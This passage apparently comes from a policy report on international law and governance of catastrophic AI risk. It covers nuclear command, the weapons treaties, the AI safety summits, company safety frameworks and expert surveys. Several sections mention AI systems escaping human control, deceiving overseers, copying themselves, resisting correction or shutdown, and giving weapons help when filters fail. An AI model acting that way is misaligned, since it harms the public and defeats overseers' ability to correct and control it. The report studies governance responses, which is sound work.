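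Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known promise on this subject in Lima on 16 November 2024, when both affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an achievement for two rivals, but it was a political statement with no legal force and no means of checking compliance. It also covered only the decision to use the weapons, not the information behind it. If an AI system analyses radar data and reports an attack with great confidence, and the president has six minutes to respond, a human still makes the decision and the promise is kept, even though the president may be doing little more than trusting the software.

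Mexico proposed a broader resolution the following year. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI will not initiate a decision to use the weapons. Few UN texts on AI describe a catastrophic risk as directly as its preamble, which warns that shorter response times, malfunctions and "hallucinations" (false output presented as fact) could have catastrophic outcomes.

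The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) that all the nuclear-weapon states voted against or abstained. China and the United States therefore did not support a text that quoted their own promise. France opposed it in committee, although French and British policy goes further than the Lima statement by extending human control to actions "critical to informing" a decision.

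The reasons are unclear, but the nuclear states may have disliked the link with disarmament, or the idea that other governments could make demands about their most secret systems. A companion resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5 according to the United Nations, makes the American position somewhat clearer. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes an American objection to "creating a global governance regime" for AI. The United States also voted against the nuclear text. In October 2026 it told the First Committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

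The principle has wide support. India, which has nuclear weapons but is outside the NPT, told the same committee on 19 October that humans should decide whether to use them, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*. The dispute is over who may write the principle down and how much of the command system it covers.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty review

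Non-nuclear states could have pressed the matter at the NPT's 2026 review conference in New York, which the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain all attended. The four-week conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called this "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

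Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to reach consensus, with some caution, to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on, rather than to AI. The final draft had already dropped the passage on AI in nuclear command, which only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts, according to InDepthNews.

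That account comes from a commentary, so it needs some caution. If it is right, the other four nuclear-weapon states were willing to accept some language on AI in a consensus document a few months after refusing to vote for Mexico's resolution. A single objection from Russia was apparently enough to remove that language. Even if states had agreed on the final draft, it would probably not have helped much, because it no longer mentioned AI.

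### When a model helps a private person

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the duties of states, a company in one country runs a general-purpose model, and a private person in another country uses it over the internet. The person gets substantial help from the model towards a chemical or biological weapon. The company has filters against such requests, but they fail, and neither government knows. Both countries have joined the BWC and the CWC.

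| | Before anyone attempts a weapon | Once an attempt comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| The person's state | Outlaw making or acquiring the weapon, and secure dangerous materials | Stop the attempt and enforce the law against the person |
| The developer's state | Outlaw deliberate assistance, and control exports of listed technology | Investigate whether anyone at the company helped knowingly, and cooperate with the other state |
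| The developer | No direct duty under the treaties, only what national law requires | The same, including any national duty to report the incident |

The person's state has the clearest duties. Article IV of the BWC obliges it to "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons on its territory, the CWC requires it to make chemical weapons a crime, and resolution 1540 covers both. A state with weak police or poorly guarded laboratories may fail in these duties, but they are still clearly its responsibility.

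The treaties apply less clearly to the developer's state. The CWC bars each party from helping "anyone" do what the treaty forbids, and requires it to apply the same ban to people and companies on its territory. But criminal law usually punishes assistance only when the helper knows or intends something, and this company was trying to refuse. The BWC's duty of prevention also covers only weapons within a state's own territory, jurisdiction or control, and the person here is working abroad.

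The answer might change if the company had tested the model beforehand, found that it gave novices serious help with such weapons, told its government and released it anyway. A government with this knowledge arguably must act. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide can apply beyond a state's borders, and that it begins when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. But the court limited that reasoning to the Genocide Convention, and the case concerned people whom a government could influence, whereas here the government would not know who the customers were. A cautious government would probably act on the company's warning, but it is unclear whether the weapons treaties require it to.

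Any duties on the developer have to come from national law. A company covered by the EU's AI Act or California's Senate Bill 53 has to plan for this kind of misuse, while a company elsewhere may answer only to ordinary criminal law and its own policies. The person could choose the model with the weakest safeguards, wherever its developer is.

Open models make the problem worse. If the company had published the model's weights, the person could have run it on a private computer, with no filter and no record for the police to find. Export controls would help little, because US controls, for example, generally exempt technology that anyone can download. The person's state would still have the same duties, but it would lose the warning that a company monitoring the model's use might have given.

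### Models before release, and control without a weapon

In all of these cases the law covers the weapon, the purpose of making it, and people who knowingly help. The treaties do not require anyone to test a model before release, delay a release that looks dangerous, or monitor how customers use the model afterwards. The OPCW may inspect a plant that makes certain chemicals in large enough quantities, even if nobody suspects wrongdoing. No international inspector has a similar right to examine a frontier model.

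States could narrow this gap without a new treaty. The BWC's parties sometimes record a shared understanding of an article at a review conference, and in 2027 they could agree that preventing biological weapons includes overseeing AI models that make such weapons easier to develop. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that measures to strengthen the BWC must cover the full range of threats, including those that AI enables.

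*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) describes calls for an international agreement on this use of AI as "disconnected from reality". The BWC's history largely supports this view, since its parties have spent four years trying to agree on an advisory body. Resolution 1540 is a partial counterexample. The Security Council adopted it seven months after the United States called for such a resolution, and it bound every state at once. But all five permanent members wanted to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from terrorists, whereas rules for frontier models would mostly restrain American and Chinese companies, and either government could veto them.

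Loss of control would remain outside the treaties even if all of this succeeded. Resolution 80/23 deals with human control, but only over nuclear command. The general-purpose criterion could cover a pathogen that an AI system produced without instructions, because a government could not keep such an agent without a peaceful reason. Prosecuting anyone would be much harder, since criminal laws require a person who intended the act and there might not be one. If a system escaped its developer's control and disabled hospitals and power grids without using any of these weapons, no state would have grounds for a complaint under the BWC, the CWC or the NPT.

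## Catastrophic risk outside the UN: summits, safety institutes and smaller groups of states

In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit on frontier models at Bletchley Park, where a large group of governments first considered the risks that the weapons treaties leave out. Britain needed no mandate to hold the summit, and it chose the subject and invited the main AI companies as well as governments. Since then, similar summits and small groups have produced most of the international texts that deal directly with catastrophic risk from general-purpose AI.

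### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They were especially concerned about cyber security and biotechnology, and they mentioned "unintended issues of control", an early diplomatic description of loss of control. They promised only to study the risks together and to each develop their own policies.

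The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, was more specific. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, signed a statement describing two kinds of model that could pose severe risks. One could give meaningful help to a non-state group that wants chemical or biological weapons. The other could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also wanted to work out shared thresholds for when a risk would be severe unless developers took precautions, and to have proposals ready for the following summit in France.

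Those thresholds never appeared. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and widened the subject to jobs, energy and the public uses of AI. About sixty countries and organisations, this time including China, signed the statement. They praised the earlier summits and called for AI to be safe, but the statement had no passage on catastrophic harm. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

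More than eighty countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration is mainly about access to AI, skills and economic growth. It treats security as a condition for public trust and favours voluntary measures by industry.

| Summit | Who signed | Passage on severe harm | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
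| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", from misuse or problems of control | Study the risks together |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade oversight | Work towards shared thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, without the US and Britain | None, only general references to safety | Make AI more open, inclusive and sustainable |
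| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, Britain and China | None, only general references to security | Widen access through voluntary initiatives |

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the language on severe harm first became more exact and then disappeared. The hosts' priorities and the change of government in Washington in January 2025 probably had more to do with the change in language than the size of the group did, since the Bletchley signatories already had very different interests and still accepted the word "catastrophic". France wanted to attract investment, India wanted to discuss what AI could do for poorer countries, and the new American administration distrusted the whole subject of AI safety.

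The decline also looks somewhat steeper in the declarations than it was, because they record only what ministers wanted to announce. By then, much of the work on catastrophic risk had moved to companies, scientists and government laboratories.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

At the Seoul summit, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, as well as Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit that would define the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level, which was stricter than anything a government had promised.

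By late 2025, twelve AI companies had published frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Hardly any company gave a numerical limit for acceptable risk or named a capability that would make it pause development.

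The criteria reflect the researchers' view of good risk management, and a company with a poor document may still be careful in practice. The lack of a stopping point is harder to excuse, because the companies had promised to stop. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has exceeded its limit if it never stated one.

The Seoul commitments left room for dispute because they set no deadline for publishing test results and named nobody to settle disagreements. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation only some weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments on transparency. Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting.

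Companies did no better on similar promises they made to the White House in 2023. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53 percent overall, but only 17 percent on protecting model weights from theft. The lower figure may understate what companies do, because they have some reason to keep security measures quiet.

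The Seoul commitments have nevertheless had a lasting effect. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the EU's code of practice contains a similar expectation. Legislators could borrow an idea that the companies had already accepted, and a company that breaks its promise can now face legal consequences in at least some places.

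Evidence about governments is thinner. The nearest thing to a check is a survey by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. It compared what 24 countries had put in place, using 22 indicators and public information up to August 2026. Most were fairly well prepared in their institutions and organisation, but weaker in safety evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A law may satisfy such an indicator without being put into practice, so the real position could be worse.

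### The International AI Safety Report

The most lasting result of the Bletchley summit may be a scientific report on the state of knowledge about advanced AI. Governments there supported it, and the British government asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About a hundred experts worked on each full edition, and a panel with members from some thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN advised them.

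The report covers general-purpose AI and divides its risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Malicious use includes help with biological weapons, and malfunctions include loss of control. The experts describe the evidence and their disagreements but do not recommend policies. This makes the findings easier for governments to accept, but endorsing the report does not commit them to any action.

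In the report, Bengio and his co-authors repeatedly describe an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may impose costly rules against dangers that turn out to be small. If they wait for firm evidence, a model may already have caused harm. Scientists can reduce this uncertainty, but someone else has to decide how much is tolerable, and the summits have not done so.

The report depends on British funding and the goodwill of governments. The United States supported the first edition but not the second, according to *Time*. A much larger group of states backs the UN's new scientific panel.

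### A network that dropped the word "safety"

Britain and the United States announced national AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. These are government teams whose technical staff test models, often before release, if the developer lets them. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for skills in biology, cyberattacks and software development. Such tests address catastrophic risk more directly than almost anything the UN's specialised agencies do.

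Other countries followed, and in November 2024 the institutes formed an international network in San Francisco. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Neither China nor India belonged to it.

The institutes and their network have changed names as the politics changed. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a technical name that may help keep the American government involved. Britain now coordinates the network.

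The members' joint tests have mostly examined testing methods. In the first, they ran the same evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. In the second, they tested safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu, and found them somewhat weaker outside English. In the third, in July 2025, they tested whether AI agents, which perform tasks with little supervision, leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

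This work is necessary. If two institutes get different answers from the same model because one translated the questions differently, their governments cannot enforce a common threshold. The network has made some progress on that problem, but it has no power to demand access to a model or delay its release. The tests that matter most for national security usually involve only a single government and a developer.

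### The Hiroshima code and the OECD

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started work on AI under Japan's presidency in May 2023. By the end of October it had agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code's list of risks is unusually frank for a diplomatic text. Under the code, developers should consider whether their models could help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, have offensive cyber capabilities, or could copy themselves or train other models.

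The OECD runs a reporting scheme for the code. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to fill in a common questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first twenty reports appeared that April, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The reports make it easier to compare companies, and a false answer would embarrass the company that gave it. But the companies describe their own conduct, and the OECD does not inspect them. Participation is also voluntary, so companies with the most to hide can stay out.

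The OECD's AI Principles of 2019 are more general. In 2024 OECD members added that people should, where appropriate, be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This addition addresses loss of control more directly than UNESCO's Recommendation does, but the Principles are not binding and do not specify how a developer should prove that a shutdown would work.

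The OECD also collects reports of AI incidents from the news. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) uses this data to show a rise from about 400 incidents in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Part of that rise must reflect greater press interest and wider use of AI. The database helps spot common harms such as fraud, but a dangerous failure inside a company will not appear in it unless the press reports it.

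### The Council of Europe's convention and its exceptions

The Framework Convention on AI is the only text discussed here that will bind states across several continents to rules on AI risks in general, once enough of them follow the EU in ratifying it. Three of the missing ratifications must come from Council of Europe members. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, none of the EU's 27 members has signed separately, so these three will probably have to come from the fifteen Council members outside the EU that have signed, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Two of the fifteen, North Macedonia and Albania, signed only in May and June 2026.

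The Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must account for the severity and likelihood of harm, continue throughout the system's life, and require testing before first use where appropriate. Each party must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. People whose rights a system has seriously affected should have a way to complain.

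None of these provisions mentions catastrophe, but an engineered pandemic would violate the right to life on an enormous scale, and a government could reasonably use the duty on risk to justify testing whether frontier models could help cause one. The duty to consider a ban is potentially stronger, but it applies to certain uses of AI, and a model may have dangerous capabilities before anyone has found a dangerous use for it.

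The convention's exceptions exclude much of what matters for extreme risk. It does not cover national defence at all. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

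If a company trains a model and keeps it for its own researchers, the last exception could apply for months. The model might already be able to help design a pathogen or interfere with the company's computers. A government could reasonably argue that risky tests bring the model back within the convention. It could also say that the model concerns national security and decline to discuss it. Governments insisted on this discretion because they did not want a human rights body to supervise their armed forces and intelligence services. The drafters may have had no other way to get the United States and Britain to sign.

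Compliance will depend mainly on domestic authorities. Each party must report to the conference of parties within two years of joining, and must set up effective oversight at home. The conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations, but it will have no inspectors. States are to settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organisation

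China attended the Bletchley summit but does not belong to the G7, the OECD or the network of institutes. In July 2025 it proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August there were 38 signatories.

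The clearest account of the agreement is Anna Sytnik's opinion piece *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026). Sytnik is a Russian expert who advises on BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Any state may join WAICO, which deals only with civilian AI. Its aims include safety, cooperation and narrowing the digital divide. Each member has one vote in the council, which seeks consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. Members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration.

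WAICO's members have equal votes but may not have equal influence. Sytnik points out that the agreement provides for no standing body of independent scientists, although WAICO intends to help coordinate AI rules and technical standards. WAICO may accept donations from governments, companies and individuals with the council's approval, but the agreement does not limit a single donor's share or require a public register of donations. The secretariat in Shanghai could therefore have considerable power over what reaches the council.

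WAICO was still being set up in November 2026. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that preparations were continuing (Yicai, 2026). He expected WAICO to concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. Russia's government has also accepted the agreement. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree, so one of the two dates may be wrong.

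Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a "first summit" of members in Beijing, where Iran asked for an ethics department and for affordable, non-discriminatory access to computing power and models. An Iranian diplomat also wanted action against the military use of AI, but WAICO is badly placed to take it because it is limited to civilian AI.

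Most members are attracted to WAICO mainly by access to training and technology. According to Sytnik, Beijing has offered developing countries 5,000 training places and promised thirty of them a weather-warning system. At least in the short term, a working warning system is more useful to these countries than another declaration on frontier models. Catastrophic risk does not seem to be a priority for WAICO. Its broad aim of safety would probably allow the council to take up the issue, but the organisation would first need people who can test models.

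Chinese experts also work on catastrophic risk. Zeng Yi, who co-led both reports for the World Internet Conference, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent contributed. The 2026 report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh lists loss of control, deception and self-replication among the catastrophic and existential risks of AI. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and ways for people to take over or shut a system down. This is close to what ministers wrote in Seoul without China. The report does not represent any government and leaves out military AI.

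### Who is in the room

In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI examined which countries belonged to seven international initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul texts. The G7 countries belonged to all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. Many more governments have since joined through the New Delhi declaration, but that text contains the least on severe harm.

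Defenders of small groups reply that only a few countries host frontier developers, and that a rule without those countries would protect nobody. They can also argue that small groups work faster, since the G7 wrote its code in about five months, whereas the CCW's parties needed more than a decade to agree on non-binding elements. A good text can also spread beyond the group that wrote it. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, and the next month the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them.

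Excluded states have a strong objection to being left out, because their citizens would also catch an engineered disease and their banks and hospitals use models they had no part in approving. António Guterres made the general point in Shanghai when he said, according to Xinhua, that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Inviting these states to endorse finished principles does not meet this objection, because the founders have already decided which dangers count. A government that worries mainly about being cut off from AI may also suspect, sometimes with reason, that rich countries will use safety as an excuse to keep the best models for themselves.

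The argument for small groups is also weaker than it looks because they need both the United States and China, and most don't include both. The institutes' network includes the United States but not China. WAICO includes China but no member of the G7 or the EU, as The Business Times notes in *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. A developer in one country can therefore point to a rival in the other that has promised nothing. The two governments did announce a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but it includes even fewer states than these groups.

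Competition between groups can also make it harder for a state to belong to more than one. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, in June 2026 and WAICO a few weeks later. WAICO's rules allow this, but Sytnik reports that the United States has drafted a warning that countries in a competing Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica. If the United States acts on the warning, smaller states may have to choose a side before they can discuss safety with everyone who builds the models.

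Small groups of states are also vulnerable to elections because their agreements are not binding. The United States signed the Bletchley declaration under one president and refused to sign the Paris statement under the next, without having to withdraw from anything. A treaty would have made the government explain itself and, usually, give notice of withdrawal, though it would not have prevented the change of policy.

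A few laboratories can develop a reliable test for CBRN uplift more quickly than 193 governments can, and they can share most of the method without revealing the dangerous details. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend giving more countries access to evaluation tools and standard methods. But technical skill does not give ten governments the right to decide how much risk the rest of the world should bear.

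## What document counts and surveys show about priorities

If a few governments should not decide alone how much risk the world accepts, everyone else's priorities matter. Treaties and declarations are poor evidence of those priorities because they record only what negotiators could agree on. Researchers have therefore tallied which dangers official documents mention, and UN bodies have asked officials, experts and campaigners which problems they would tackle first.

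### Existential risk in the UN's library

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN Digital Library for mentions of existential risks, meaning threats to human civilisation or humanity's survival, and counted them by type of danger. Nuclear war accounted for 67 of the 97 mentions, or 69 percent. The other 30 were about other dangers or existential risk in general.

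Boyd and Wilson concluded that the UN was neglecting these threats. They wanted member states to press for action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes, like the existing efforts against nuclear war and asteroids.

The count is badly out of date for AI. It appeared two years before ChatGPT's release and four years before the General Assembly adopted its first resolutions on AI. The total is also so small that a few new documents would change the result. Twenty more mentions of AI, with nothing else changed, would reduce nuclear war's share to 57 percent. Anyone who repeated the search would also have to decide how to classify resolution 80/23, which concerns AI in nuclear command.

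Even a current count would not measure effort. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, dealt with atomic energy and atomic weapons, so delegates have had eight decades to write about the subject, whether or not they reduced the danger. Asteroids have at most 30 mentions in Boyd and Wilson's count, yet observatories and space agencies run an international asteroid warning network, which the Assembly welcomed in 2013. A near-total lack of mentions is somewhat better evidence of low effort, because UN bodies seldom do sustained work on a subject without producing documents about it.

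### The UN's inventory of its own instruments

In a 2024 white paper, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination tried to list the laws and other texts that UN organisations could already use to govern AI. The organisations named more than 50. The annex has about 70 entries because it also includes reports, websites and practical tools. It marks which entries are binding and sorts them by how closely they concern AI, from texts about AI itself, to texts on an "interrelated" subject such as data or copyright, to general texts that could apply to AI.

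All the entries about AI itself in the annex are non-binding, including UNESCO's Recommendation, the WHO's guidance on AI in health and UNICEF's guidance on AI for children. Of the 25 entries marked as binding, 20 are general texts, such as the human rights covenants and the convention on civil aviation, and five deal with related subjects, such as copyright in the Berne Convention.

The number of entries means little by itself, because one entry covers more than 100 ITU technical standards while others are guides for city governments. The annex also wrongly marks the Sendai Framework, a voluntary 2015 agreement on reducing disaster risk, as binding.

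The annex includes the Biological Weapons Convention, which the UN's disarmament office listed, but not the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the CCW. The Board called the list indicative and built it from the organisations' own answers, so a treaty could be missing because nobody named it. The OPCW, which carries out chemical inspections, was not among the respondents. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded but has no entry. A reader who relied on this inventory would underestimate how much international law already applies to weapons made with AI.

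Another annex describes the main risks of AI under ten headings:

- the difficulty of designing rules for AI
- systems that nobody can fully explain
- decentralised models that are hard to monitor
- problems with data, copyright, patents and cyber security
- the gap between rich and poor countries
- principles without enforcement
- the power of private companies
- the exclusion of disadvantaged groups
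- effects on work
- the environmental footprint

None of the headings covers loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. The closest passages mention large-scale cyberattacks and malicious users, with "troll bots" that spread misinformation as the main example of malicious use. The annex cites the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments, but only to note that the market had kept growing.

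The document's summary says that many leaders have voiced concern about existential risks from AI. Near the end of its recommendations, the document calls for further deliberation on "whether the United Nations system can play a role" in addressing these risks and complex AI-driven attacks on states.

The first question was whether the UN should be involved at all, and only then how. UN staff cannot give themselves new powers, so that caution is understandable. But they were bolder elsewhere in the white paper, where they counted a 1999 convention on child labour among the texts that apply to AI. They could have treated the right to life the same way, as a reason to examine extreme risks without waiting for a new mandate.

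### Counts of mostly national texts

The largest count comes from an MIT project that sorted more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents on AI by the risks they cover. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which scores each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 risks. A document gets 1 if it never mentions the risk, 2 if it mentions it briefly, and 3 if it sets out clear measures against it, usually in at least a paragraph. The researchers chose an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to do the scoring after comparing several models with human reviewers on six documents, a rather small test for a collection of this size.

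Hung and colleagues then examined the 684 documents in the collection that came from US federal authorities between January 2020 and January 2026. They measured breadth (the share of documents that mention a risk) and depth (the share of those that reach the top score). The documents mentioned system security, AI reliability and governance failures relatively often, and environmental harm and dangerous interactions among several AI systems much less often. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described measures in any detail.

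The scores measure how much attention a risk gets in official documents, and Hung and colleagues warn that they don't measure whether the risk is under control. The collection includes proposals that never became law, which makes the government look more active than it was. It also mostly excludes general laws. For example, it would leave out the 1989 US law that makes biological weapons a crime, although that law would apply to someone who used AI to make one.

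Schwab and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting individual provisions and recording where they had looked for a rule and found none. They focused on general-purpose models because of their particular dangers, including offensive cyber capabilities, behaviour that resists correction or shutdown, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In each of twenty jurisdictions, they looked for rules on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

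Coverage was fairly broad but shallow. Sixteen jurisdictions had at least one provision in three or more of the four areas, and eleven had at least one in all four, but only five had more than one in every area. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings.

Bans also concerned what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. The difference affects how early a government can act against a catastrophic risk. If it bans only the use of AI to make a pathogen, it can prosecute someone who tries, but if it bans models with that ability, it can act before anyone does. Only a ban on capabilities would help much against loss of control, where there may be no user with a criminal purpose.

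These counts mostly cover national texts, and the analysis of 684 documents covers only the United States, but they give some idea of what governments could bring to an international negotiation. Diplomats can more easily propose a rule that already works at home, and very few governments have their own rule for evaluating frontier models.

### What UN organisations consider urgent

For its white paper, the Board also surveyed 57 UN entities, and 45 replied. Most respondents put biased data, discrimination and the widening digital divide among the top three AI risks for the UN to address. Misinformation came next, followed by the rapid release of AI without adequate safeguards, and cyber security. Nearly all respondents wanted the UN to prioritize building the skills of public administrations.

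A response rate of almost 80 percent is good, but the survey asked what the UN should prioritise, not what could do the most damage. An official might consider an engineered pandemic the worst possible outcome and still think the UN would be more useful in training civil servants. People also tend to recommend work their own organisation knows how to do. The respondents included UNICEF, UN Women, the refugee agency and the World Food Programme, all of which see discrimination and unequal access in their daily work. Each organisation gave one reply, so UN Tourism counted as much as the Office for Disarmament Affairs.

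The survey is therefore good evidence of what the UN's existing organisations are ready to do. It suggests that if states leave catastrophic risk to these organisations, few will put it first. It can't show that catastrophic risk is unimportant, or even that the respondents believed it was.

### The experts' Pulse Check

In May 2024 the office of the UN's technology envoy surveyed AI experts about risks on behalf of the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) reports the results of this "AI Risk Global Pulse Check". The 348 respondents came from 68 countries and answered in a personal capacity. About half were nationals of Western countries, a group that includes the United States, Canada and Australia.

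The experts rated how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. The table shows the results for nine of them.

| Possible harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to reliable information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Intentional use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% |
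| Malicious use by non-state groups, such as crime or terrorism | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised communities | 67% |
| State use that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
| Harm to workers, such as unemployment | 52% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems, such as sudden market crashes | 38% |

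Loss of control came second to last among the 14 harms, but this is hard to interpret because the question covered only harms within a year and a half. An expert who thought that people would probably lose control of AI in 2035 could truthfully have answered "not concerned". The item also covered deception and manipulation by AI agents, which can be fairly minor. A 42 percent share is arguably quite high for a harm within such a short period.

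The survey cannot isolate CBRN uplift because its category of malicious use by non-state groups would include both a terrorist who used AI to make a nerve agent and a gang that used it for online fraud. The 72 percent could reflect either concern, or both.

The Pulse Check suggests that worry about loss of control extends beyond rich countries. On a scale from 1 to 5, experts from outside the Western group gave it an average of 3.28, compared with 2.95 for Western experts. Of the 14 harms, only inaccurate information in critical fields such as medicine had a larger gap in the same direction, and only slightly. Both groups still put loss of control near the bottom of their lists.

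The sample was broad but not random. The technology envoy's office invited people from its own contacts and the advisory body's, then added others, often on the recommendation of earlier respondents. Only 127 of the 348 respondents said they had technical expertise in training or developing AI. They were slightly less concerned about most of the harms than the other respondents.

A newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026), deals with some of these problems. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds. In a Delphi study like this one, participants answer anonymously, which makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the group, and they can revise their views between rounds. The experts rated probability and severity separately. A single question about "concern" tends to hide the difference, which matters for extreme risks because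 an unlikely disaster can still deserve attention.

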